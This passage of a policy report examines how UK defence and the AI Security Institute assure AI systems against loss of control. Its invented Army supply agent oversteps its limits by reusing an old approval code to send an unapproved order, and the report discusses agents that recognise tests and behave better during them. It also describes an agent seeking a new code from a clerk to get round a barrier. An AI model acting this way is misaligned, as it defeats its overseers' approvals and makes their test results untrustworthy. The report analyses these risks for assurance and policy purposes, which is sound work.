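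The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in 2026. Its ethics panel was already discussing an updated policy document in December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The panel felt that earlier documents had tried to convince people of AI's potential, and that new ones should explain the benefits and limitations of particular products. It also wanted case studies to show who makes decisions besides senior officers.

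The main addition in 2026 was the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre wrote for people who build, buy and use AI. It supplements the directive. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook covers a system's whole life because risks change over time and need continuous management.

In its 2025 report on the senior officers, the Ministry of Defence described turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems as an "ongoing task". *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the directive's requirements and the practical challenges of putting them into effect.

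AI agents add to the difficulty because, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), they may break assumptions behind conventional testing. Testers normally assume that they can specify a system's possible behaviour and inputs in advance, that it will do the same thing when they repeat a test, that its objectives will stay the same, and that people can supervise it. The mine-hunting software roughly fits these assumptions because it has one job and a limited set of actions, but an agent with access to email, databases and the internet does not. The paper's suggested remedies include a bounded mission, limits that software can enforce, and tests that cover all of an agent's actions as well as its final result.

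## One AI agent assessed under both approaches

The two approaches are easier to compare on a single system. This example and its figures are invented. An Army headquarters buys an AI agent to plan its deliveries of fuel, food and spare parts. A software company built the agent on a commercial frontier model. The agent can read stock records, book lorries, email depots and place orders, and it handles about 200 tasks a day. Its instructions require an officer's approval for any order above £50,000.

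Suppose the agent has two faults. About once in 200 tasks, it gets a quantity wrong and a depot receives too little fuel. The other fault appears only when a deadline is about to pass and nobody can reach the approving officer. In half of those cases, the agent copies an approval code from an earlier order and uses it to send the new one. Nobody told it to do this, but its developer trained it to finish tasks, and the old code lets it finish.

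### What each approach would look for

Researchers following AISI's approach would want to know what the underlying model can do and tends to do, such as whether it can obtain passwords or hide what it has done. They would care little about the short fuel delivery. They might simulate a headquarters with an absent officer and read the record of each run. They would treat a copied code as a serious finding even if the fuel arrived on time. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, such findings inform policy and guide work with developers.

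A defence team applying JSP 936 would start by setting performance targets for the conditions in which the agent has to work, and would compare the agent with the staff officers who previously did the planning. The Ministry of Defence accepts some wrong outputs from some systems if the overall outcome is acceptable, so the short deliveries might pass if human planners did no better. The copied code would be a failure under this approach too, provided the team had written a requirement about approvals and tested the agent against it.

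The supplier would have to show why using somebody else's model had not undermined confidence in the product. The ministry concedes that it is hard to assure third-party software as thoroughly as software written to order.

| | AISI's approach | The MOD's approach |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A dangerous ability, or a tendency to break limits, even if the delivery arrives | Performance or harm outside agreed bounds, whatever the cause |
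| What testers examine | Mainly the model, often in scenarios designed to provoke bad conduct | The whole system, across its intended conditions and at their edges |
| What evidence suffices | There is no pass mark | Enough to satisfy the risk owner, given how heavily people rely on the agent |
| Who decides | The developer decides on release | The Army for lower risks, senior officials or ministers for higher ones |
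| What happens afterwards | AISI tells the developer and government what it found | Staff monitor the agent and withdraw it if it goes out of bounds |
| The short fuel delivery | Of little interest | Tolerable if rare enough |
| The copied code | A central finding | A failure, if somebody thought to look for it |

The defence team has the advantage of testing the whole system. The same model would be much less dangerous if approval codes expired after one use, and a test of the model alone would not show this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the same argument about AI evaluation in general, based on an audit of existing benchmarks.

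### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the team gives the agent 3,000 test tasks and it never breaks an instruction. If the true chance of a breach is *p* per task, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tasks the bound is 0.1%, or one task in 1,000.

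This means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe.

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, that no run affects another, that each kind of task comes up as often in testing as in service, and that testers notice every breach. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets similar conditions for reactor software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, adds that the system must start each test in the same state. An agent that keeps notes between tasks would break this condition. Testers could wipe its memory before each test, but the agent they tested would then differ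 from the one in service.

Developers can also weaken the evidence unintentionally. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case where they have already tuned a system to pass. If the supplier adjusted the agent until it handled those same 3,000 tasks, the clean record would be weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

Now suppose the deadline and the absent officer coincide in one task in 10,000. The agent copies a code in half of those tasks, so the rate of breaches is one in 20,000. The headquarters could expect five breaches in 100,000 tasks, or 500 days' work. The chance that 3,000 representative runs include at least one breach is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. In the other 86% of cases, the team would see no breaches. The bound of one in 1,000 would still be correct, because the actual rate is well below it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a breach,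 the team would need about 60,000 runs.

These figures assume that the rare situations are spread evenly. If a storm cut the telephone lines for a day, all five breaches might happen in one afternoon, and a test based on orders from ordinary days would miss them all.

Staging the rare situation on purpose takes far fewer runs. The agent copies the code in half of such runs, so five of them would have a 97% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.5⁵). AISI's scenarios work this way, and JSP 936 requires tests of realistic edge cases. However, somebody has to think of the situation first.

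### When the agent recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in service. Suppose instead that it always recognises a test and never copies a code during one. Its failure rate in testing is then zero, whatever it does in service, so three million clean runs are no more informative than three. If it recognises nine tests in ten, regardless of the task, its failure rate in testing falls to one in 200,000, and the chance that 3,000 runs reveal the fault drops from 14% to about 1.5%.

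Statisticians studied a version of this problem before AI agents existed. Salako and Zhao consider tests so strongly linked that one success guarantees the next. Software that fails more than once in 10,000 demands could then have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run. They suggest ordinary causes for such a link, such as tests that are too easy or a checking method that misses failures. An AI agent that recognised when it was being tested would produce the same effect, because every run would share the same flaw.

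They also show that if an assessor allows even a small chance of such links, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of clean tests can therefore be a reason to suspect the tests.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers asked directly, with questions chosen to bring out this ability, so the scores do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being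 tested, or whether it behaves differently when it suspects that it is.

There is some evidence on both points. In AISI's sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues found that two Anthropic models raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 13% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got better safety scores. It also describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. These experiments are stronger evidence because they suggest that recognising a test causes some of the difference in behaviour. None of this evidence shows that an Army planning agent would hide a copied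 code.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does not always spoil the test, either. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the surroundings. An absent officer and a handy old code might look like a trap to the agent in real use too, and the test would then still be a fair guide to its behaviour. Clues that exist only in tests, such as unconvincing emails from invented depots, make the results less reliable. For ordinary coding tasks, AISI built a simulation so realistic that the best of the models could tell it from real use only 62% of the time, though the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. An Army team could make its own test more realistic by replaying real orders from past exercises.

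JSP 936 comes close to addressing this problem. The Ministry of Defence directive requires teams that test AI outside the final operational system to analyse and mitigate the differences between the two settings. But its examples of such differences are computer hardware and inputs. A team that followed these examples would check whether the agent ran properly on the new machines, but would not check whether the agent could detect that it had moved from the test system to the operational one.

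### How safety engineers handle rare failures

So far the comparison has favoured the AI researchers, but safety engineers have known for decades that tests without a failure cannot establish very low failure rates. ONR regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, and calculates that about 46,000 tests without a failure would support it at 99% confidence. Unless the operator makes a robust case for something better, inspectors should allow a claim of only about three failures in ten demands.

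Engineers combine several systems when they need more reliability than one can offer. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million demands. The designers typically claimed a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for the main protection system and one in 10,000 for the backup, and multiplied the two. Multiplying is valid only if the systems do not tend to fail together, and the designers' argument relied on the backup being simple hardware. ONR says that nobody has yet settled how to demonstrate such independence for two complex computer systems.

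The Army could apply this lesson to its agent by making the ordering system reject any used code. This would be a better backup than a second AI model that checked for copied codes, which might share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company had trained both. The agent could still try an old code, but the order would fail, and nobody would need to understand the agent's goals to predict that. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of military flying, takes a similar view of AI in aircraft. It warns that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the surrounding system.

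Engineers use hazard analysis to decide where to put such barriers, starting from a harm and working back to its possible causes. An analyst who asked how an unapproved order could go out might list a forged code, a stolen code, a reused code and an officer who approves orders without reading them. The analyst would not need to know about misalignment to list the reused code. A good hazard analysis could therefore reveal the agent's worst fault before any test, which is the best argument against a sharp contrast between the two approaches.

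Hazard analysis is less suited to a component that looks for ways around a barrier. If the ordering system rejected the old code, the agent might email a clerk and ask for a new one. The analyst would then have to treat the agent as a security expert treats an intruder, but one with a legitimate account. Engineers plan for hostile people, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to join them.

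### Safety cases from nuclear power to frontier AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York. Other industries followed, including carmaking and healthcare. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a particular diagram format. The format shows how arguments and evidence support each claim, so that a critic can find weaknesses in the reasoning or evidence. In September, the Ministry of Defence (2026) issued safety rules that link safety case reports to the points at which a project needs approval.

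Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI developers should write safety cases too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the idea the same year. Its *Safety cases at AISI* announces research on safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. The document takes its definition of a safety case from the MOD's Defence Standard 00-56, which JSP 936 also applies to military AI.

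In 2024 AISI thought a fairly simple argument was enough for existing models, because they lacked the abilities needed for irreversible loss of control. It later published a template for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous ability, which it called a proof of concept. It said a full case would also need evidence about the organisation, such as its safety culture and staff training. Arguments of this kind become harder to make as models improve. They would not work for the Army's agent, because copying a code takes no unusual skill.

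For much more capable models, the AI Security Institute said that nobody could yet write a full safety case covering loss of control. Researchers disagreed about whether such models would try to subvert safety measures, and every method of preventing it depended on unanswered scientific questions. The institute planned to write "sketches" instead, which set out the argument and leave gaps where evidence is missing.

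Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout design and manufacture, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most safety cases for frontier AI rely on tests of a finished model. The York researchers warn that such a case could become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

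This criticism also applies to the Army's agent. ONR expects evidence both that the makers built the software well and that independent experts have checked it. The Army could commission the checks, but the model's developer would hold most of the evidence about how it trained the model. AISI faced the same difficulty when it investigated Mythos 5. Better records would not solve the whole problem, because AI developers know much less about how a change in training affects what a model will do under pressure than engineers know about how the shape of a turbine blade affects its strength.

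### What a safety case for the agent would have to show

The main claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm by acting outside its instructions while it plans supplies for this headquarters. To support it, the team would need evidence for several narrower claims:

- *The barriers hold.* People playing the part of the agent, with all its access and plenty of time, fail to get an unapproved order through.
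- *The agent rarely tries.* The team stages the rare situation 300 times, after the supplier has fixed the fault, and sees no copied code. The 3/*n* rule puts the breach rate in that situation below 1%. Since the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks, the overall bound is one breach in a million tasks. Ordinary representative runs would need three million clean results to support the same figure.
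- *The tests are fair.* The agent cannot reliably tell the staged runs from real work, or behaves the same when it can.
- *Staff would notice.* At the original fault rate there would be one breach every 100 days on average, so occasional spot checks would probably miss it. The ordering system should report every rejected code.
- *The headquarters can manage without the agent.* Staff plan a week's deliveries by hand, and do so again every year.

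The figure of one in a million depends on the other claims. It is reliable only if the team knows how often the rare situation arises, the staged version resembles the real one, and no other situation leads to the same breach. Ordinary runs are still useful because they can expose faults that nobody anticipated, if those faults are common enough.

The last claim deals with dependence on AI, which no test of the model could measure.

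Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. Under the principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable, which the 2022 strategy applies to AI, the risk owner can stop adding protection when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This works for the Army's agent because the worst outcome is serious but limited. Feakins and colleagues observe that the usual method combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a tiny chance of a catastrophe for humanity makes the risk appear infinite, because the severity does. They think the principle eases this problem, but somebody still has to judge what is proportionate to a catastrophe.

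### Where the difference is real

Some of the disagreement comes from different terminology. Feakins and colleagues note that AI researchers describe a "threat model" where engineers describe a hazardous event. An engineer might also use "barrier" or "constraint" for what AISI calls control. AISI and the engineer would both regard the copied code as unacceptable and want the ordering system to reject it.

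The approaches differ more in their assumptions. Most engineering tests rely on the assumption that the thing under test behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. AISI checks that assumption, and this changes which evidence counts. A defence team with 60,000 clean runs could think it had a strong case, while an AISI researcher would first ask how many of those runs the agent had recognised as tests.

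The two approaches also differ in what can be done with a finding. The Army can restrict the agent to drafting plans or refuse it altogether, while AISI can only report what it finds. AISI's knowledge of how models behave under pressure would be most useful to someone with the Army's power to restrict or refuse an agent.

The gap over test recognition would be the easiest to close. Teams must already examine differences between test and service conditions, and the ministry could add test recognition to those differences without changing its view of what AI is or adopting the phrase "loss of control".

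## How frontier models enter defence and who checks them

The Army's agent in the example ran on a commercial model that the Army had neither built nor trained. The Ministry of Defence now wants its staff to use many such models, which will require combining the civilian and defence approaches to loss of control.

### The letter of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, five defence leaders wrote to the whole Ministry of Defence about AI. They included John Healey, then defence secretary, and Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces. They wanted to move quickly mainly because of competition. The war in Ukraine had shown how AI could speed up military decisions, and they wrote that Britain would lose its advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries.

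They said they would aim to provide frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications", including on secret networks. They would also work with the US government to get access to American models. All civil servants are to have objectives for using AI, and the leaders want staff to give up "scepticism and occasional use" and make AI part of their daily work.

The leaders' claim that AI capabilities double every four months probably comes from measurements of how long a task AI can complete alone. In his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), given the same day, Knighton made the narrower claim that this length was doubling every four or five months for cyber tasks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI's figure for the doubling time on cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to below five by February,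 and has probably fallen further since.

In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent at the end of November, AISI's directors drew a very different lesson from fast progress. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

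Defence leaders therefore treat rapid progress as a reason to adopt AI sooner, while AISI treats it as a reason to doubt that oversight will keep up. Both could be right, in which case the ministry would be bringing in new models when they were hardest to check.

Knighton told his audience that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and slightly hoped that progress would slow down. But he argued that existing models could already transform warfare, so Britain had to act whether or not they improved.

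The letter also promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, with detailed plans from each part of defence. Knighton said it would come out later in the year, but the ministry does not appear to have published it by early December. The best public guide to its contents so far is the letter's list of actions, which the leaders said would form part of it.

One of those actions is a regular briefing on frontier AI that will cover what the models can do, what adversaries can do and intend, and how Britain and its partners compare. The listed topics do not include what models tend to do without being told, although AISI has been studying this behaviour. The leaders also promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, which could include it.

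### A taskforce with fewer controls

The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, began work under Knighton at about the same time. It has four jobs:

- combining intelligence from many sources
- building a live picture of radio and other electromagnetic signals
- automating military planning
- putting swarms of AI-enabled drones into use.

According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". Knighton said it can recruit outside the normal process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. None of these exemptions is from a safety rule, and the announcement says the taskforce will still work within "strict policies and assurance processes", so JSP 936 presumably applies to it.

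Still, spending controls and safety controls partly overlap. Under JSP 936, major risks go to the bodies that approve requirements and investments. If a project no longer passes through some of those bodies, somebody else has to review its risks, and neither the announcement nor the speech says who. The ministry may have settled this internally.

Knighton called the new approach "reframing the risk balance" and said, "The greater the opportunity, the greater the risks we should be prepared to run." Commanders have long reasoned this way, and it makes sense when the possible harm is limited and they can estimate it. It is a poor guide to harm so great that no military gain could justify it, which is why JSP 936 has a rule to stop work when catastrophic risks are present. Weighing risk against opportunity also requires an estimate of the risk, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how a frontier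 model will behave under pressure.

The planning work is the closest of the four to the Army example. Knighton complained that military headquarters had grown greatly over the past 20 to 30 years and said their planning was slow. He wants planning to change from people enabled by technology to "technology enabled by people", starting with several AI agents working together in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas.

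Officers would remain accountable for the plans, but a headquarters that shrank because agents did most of the planning might soon be unable to manage without the agents. The 2023 discussion paper suggested that people could give up control in this way. The June letter requires every major exercise to include AI and does not call for any exercise without it. JSP 936 does include a safeguard, since it expects staff to train in other methods, but the leaders treat adoption as more urgent.

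The ministry has also set up an AI Expert Advisory Group, whose members cover ethics, frontier AI and military operations. Neither the announcement nor Knighton's speech gives the group any power to stop a project.

### What it would take to evaluate any model

In the letter, the leaders promise to work with AISI to "explore the development" of an ability to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task", but they do not commit to building it.

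Testing every new model on every task would be a very large job. Suppose defence used ten models, each for 40 tasks, and suppliers replaced each model every six months, which is about how often Knighton thinks the ministry must update its assumptions about AI. This would produce 20 new models and 800 combinations of model and task a year, or more than two combinations a day. Giving each combination the 3,000 test runs used in the Army example would take 2.4 million runs a year. Computers could do most of the running, but people would have to decide what counts as success at each task and what the results mean.

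Dividing the work would be a sensible way to reduce it. AISI could examine each new model once for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and defence teams could test the whole system for each use. AISI already has suitable software in Inspect, its free framework for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

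Being told to evaluate models rapidly would probably affect what a team tested, because performance and resistance to hackers would be easier to measure than the risk of losing control. A team can score a model on tasks with right answers within hours, but needs much longer to understand the model's tendencies. After the July incident, AISI spent more than two months investigating Mythos 5 and still could not confirm the cause.

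AISI has always refused to designate a system as safe, but this does not rule out the joint work. The letter refers to evaluating models, not certifying them, and under the ministry's own rules the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AISI would supply evidence for that decision. A busy project team might, however, mistake AISI's testing for approval.

If the ministry runs a model on a secret network cut off from the internet, the model cannot act against outsiders online, as Mythos 5 did. But the developer cannot monitor it there either, so the ministry has to do all the monitoring. The ministry would also need secure places to test the model on realistic secret material. CSIS recommends giving the AI Model Arena, the ministry's pilot testing platform, the money and secure facilities to work at the right levels of classification. CSIS also points out that there is no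 defined route for passing the platform's results to the people who monitor a system once it is in service.

### AISI's work with defence so far

Ministers announced AISI's partnership with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, in February 2025, when they renamed the institute. They said the two would work together "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". The risks they listed in the announcement were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud, all of which involve people misusing AI.

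Later that month, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary and the minister in charge of AISI, took a wider view of security in a letter. Citing an international report on AI safety, he wrote that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as misuse by malicious people. He also placed the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says more about the partnership, as do two other official texts:

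| Text | Purpose of the work with defence | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK government announcement, February 2025 | To assess risks from frontier AI, with examples of misuse | Not named |
| AI Security Institute research agenda | To understand existing threats and what models can do | In a separate programme on autonomous systems |
| UK government factsheet, December 2025 | To monitor developments, deal with cyber threats and build resilience | In a separate item on funding for alignment research |
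| Ministry of Defence letter, June 2026 | To explore ways of evaluating any model | Not named |

None of these texts rules out joint work on loss of control, and "risks posed by frontier AI" could easily include it. But wherever officials give details, they link defence to threats from other people and place loss of control elsewhere. The ministry was also not one of the four bodies that issued the October 2026 measures against AI risks.

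Neither side appears to have published any results from the work on assurance. Some results may be secret, since AISI says its methods are too sensitive to publish in full. The work has not necessarily stalled, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has tested a model for defence use with loss of control in mind.

AISI's autonomous systems team would have a good deal in common with defence engineers. It maps risks with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which maps the combinations of causes that can lead to a failure. Another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, examines who or what controls each part of a system and how a control or warning could go wrong. The team is interested in future work on how developers might lose control of a model inside their own laboratories. An armed force that uses the finished model faces a different problem, because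 it has weapons and secret networks but did not train the model.

The partnership with Dstl drew criticism from the start. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership as a sign that the British government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The group objected that such models themselves threaten national security because they have cyber vulnerabilities. The announcement was about assessing risks, not using the models, but the June 2026 letter proved the group right about the direction of policy.

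### When control means sovereignty

In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked the ministry about the strategic risks of frontier AI being concentrated in a few foreign countries. In his written answer, *National Security* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard agreed that this raised challenges. He said the government had to balance getting the capabilities it wanted against "the assurance and freedom of action we need". He said it would manage the problem by working closely with trusted allies and industry and investing in British skills and technology.

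The question was about foreign suppliers, so naturally the answer was too. But other defence writing also uses "control" mainly to mean independence from other countries. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop its own military AI without giving up its autonomy or its alliance with the United States. AI safety researchers usually want a kill switch so that people can stop a system, while the fear in the defence debate is that a foreign government could use one to stop Britain's systems.

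In June, Knighton used "control" in a third sense when he said that the West must control access to its best models to keep them from adversaries. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which is the sense used in the civilian papers. Ministers could succeed at one kind of control and fail at another, since a model built by a British company on British computers could still keep running after being ordered to stop.

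The worry about foreign suppliers is reasonable, and it applies to AISI as well as the armed forces. Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on military AI on 22 September. The same week, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days. For the most sensitive uses, they propose "sovereign assurance", in which British firms would do the testing and AISI would help set the standard for those firms.

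AISI can only ask companies for their models, but the ministry, as a customer, could make access for testing a condition of purchase and extend that access to AISI. This would not help if the US government blocked the sale, but it would give AISI a right it does not have today.

The government is also trying to depend less on any one supplier. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announces a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems underneath. The contract is part of Taskforce RAID's work. A second firm, Doubleword, will give the government access to open-weight models on British computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no foreign supplier can switch it off.

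Both contracts could help with loss of control, because a team that can swap models can quickly remove one that misbehaves. But models differ greatly in what they tend to do, as AISI's simulations after the July incident showed, so test results for one model are weak evidence about its replacement. The easier the software makes a swap, the more the ministry will depend on its rule that teams must assure a model again after changing it. An open-weight model also has no supplier to monitor its use or withdraw it.

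### Money, buyers and skills

Funding comes largely from the Defence Investment Plan, which covers £298 billion of defence spending over four years. Ministers aim to spend 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies, including AI, and have reserved £1.6 billion up to 2030 for UK Defence Innovation, the unit that tries to get new technology to the front line quickly. The plan also includes more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson.

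The ministry used to take an average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, but since April 2026 it has had a route for buying software and AI that is meant to take three months. CSIS supports faster buying but concludes that none of these reforms yet gives the ministry a process that can deliver AI safely and responsibly at the speed it wants.

Part of the problem is in the contracts. CSIS explains that the ministry's standard intellectual property terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. A team preparing a safety case may therefore have no contractual right to the evidence it needs about how the supplier made the model, and will find it hard to demand that evidence once the contract is signed.

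The ministry also needs people who can judge the evidence. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) describes a gap between the ministry's rhetoric about AI and the reality, and says officials too often treated AI as a novelty. According to CSIS, the committee found that AI expertise had little influence on purchasing decisions. The committee urged the ministry to identify gaps in its skills and make it easier for specialists to move between civilian and defence work.

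The committee also told the ministry to become more comfortable taking risks, and ministers and commanders have acted on that advice. Progress on skills has been slower. Every defence organisation that reported on responsible AI in 2025 still said it was short of qualified experts. Taking more risks is harder to justify when a department has too few people who can judge how large those risks are.

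The MPs chose not to examine whether defence could use AI safely, reliably and accountably, because a House of Lords committee had already covered those questions. But the Lords committee had studied AI in weapons, so neither inquiry gave much attention to the safety of general-purpose models that plan deliveries or summarise intelligence. Many of the uses in the June 2026 letter are of this kind.

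### The critics of 2026

Cole and Wilkinson warned in October that rapid investment in military AI could undermine the security it was meant to provide unless the government also paid for safeguards. They support using AI in defence but think the harm from moving too fast is already visible in other countries' wars.

One of their examples is an American strike on a school in Iran. An AI system reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error. UN investigators believe there are reasonable grounds to consider the strike a potential war crime. If this account is correct, unreliable data and failed human oversight were enough for an AI to do terrible harm without a goal of its own. In June, Knighton had cited the American campaign in Iran as an example of AI speeding up target identification.

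Overton (2026) similarly argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors raise doubts about human control. The complaint about secrecy is the easiest to check. The ministry has published its main rules but few figures on how teams apply them, and its 2025 report on responsible AI explicitly leaves out the wider impacts of adopting AI.

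The ministry set out its position in June, before either article appeared. In the launch announcement, it promised that "meaningful oversight" would remain central to the taskforce's work. Knighton said that defence would not compromise on responsible use and that people, not machines, would remain accountable for decisions, especially about lethal force. He added that Britain's adversaries would not hold back for ethical reasons.

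Clear accountability gives commanders a strong reason to check an AI system's recommendations and lets investigators know whom to question afterwards. But commanders may still lack the time or information to notice a mistake. The taskforce was created to speed up military decisions, so the time for such checks is likely to shrink unless commanders deliberately protect it.

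## Which parts of government own the risk

When the Ministry of Defence uses an AI system, a named person owns the risk and can refuse to accept it. Anyone with that role for loss of control across government is much harder to find. Owning that risk would include gathering evidence, deciding how much risk is acceptable, writing rules, and taking charge when something goes wrong. Ministers have clearly given AISI the job of gathering evidence, but have said less about who does the rest.

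### The question about a definition

On 20 February 2026, an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, replied on 5 March in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Narayan wrote that AI models could pose new risks "by behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", and that many experts took seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control. AISI was researching both the abilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to "engage in misaligned actions". It was also backing the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing up to £27 million for research. The government would legislate on AI where there was evidence of serious gaps.

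He did not define loss of control or address the question about other departments. His reply does not show whether the MOD shares a definition with civilian departments, has its own, or has none. His phrase about evading human control came closest to a definition, but it leaves out cases where people hand over too much control.

The omission is odd because Narayan's department had described the risk quite clearly in 2023, when it founded AISI. Ministers often give general replies to specific questions, so this one isn't evidence that departments disagree. But the government already had advice on the point when Narayan replied. It had commissioned the American research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, and RAND had published its report seven months earlier, in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that governments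 and AI developers agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

The lack of an agreed definition would cause problems as soon as anyone had to report incidents. Suppose one hospital's scheduling agent ignores an order to stop and runs for another ten minutes, while another hospital can no longer run its clinics when its agent is offline. The Cabinet Office's narrow wording, about evading oversight, covers only the first incident, but the wider 2023 wording could cover both. Two departments using different wording would count different incidents and might not notice.

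### Evidence, coordination and regulation

A few months before Narayan's reply, a peer asked whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI could mean for national security. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, another minister in the science department, replied in November 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligent systems, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". She said AISI's role was to build an evidence base so the government could understand the security implications, and she listed loss of control among the risks it studied. She did not say whether anyone had carried out the assessment.

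The science department also had a team to coordinate the response, the Central AI Risk Function. According to the House of Lords Library, the department set it up in autumn 2023 to work with AISI on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The team was probably the closest thing to an owner of the risk on the civilian side. Burnham broke up the department in July 2026, and Narayan did not mention the team when he set out the new government's policy to Parliament in October. It may well continue elsewhere in government.

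Ministers' default position is that existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use. A medical regulator, for instance, covers medical AI. The same reasoning would make the MOD responsible for AI in the armed forces, which fits its existing rules.

This arrangement is sensible for software that stays in one place and does one job. It is less suited to an agent that copies itself between several companies' computers, since no regulator covers everywhere it might reach. The arrangement also focuses on the organisations using a model rather than the company that trained it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that many regulators tackle some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but the same gap would matter if people lost control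 of a widely used system.

### MI5's warning

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, said in his annual speech on threats to the country on 16 October 2025 that MI5 needed to "scope out" possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This makes ownership of the risk harder to work out than if civilian departments dealt with loss of control and the security services dealt only with hostile people.

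He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as broadly a technological optimist. But he expected organisations like MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking deeply about what defending the country might require in future. He said AI might never "mean" any harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

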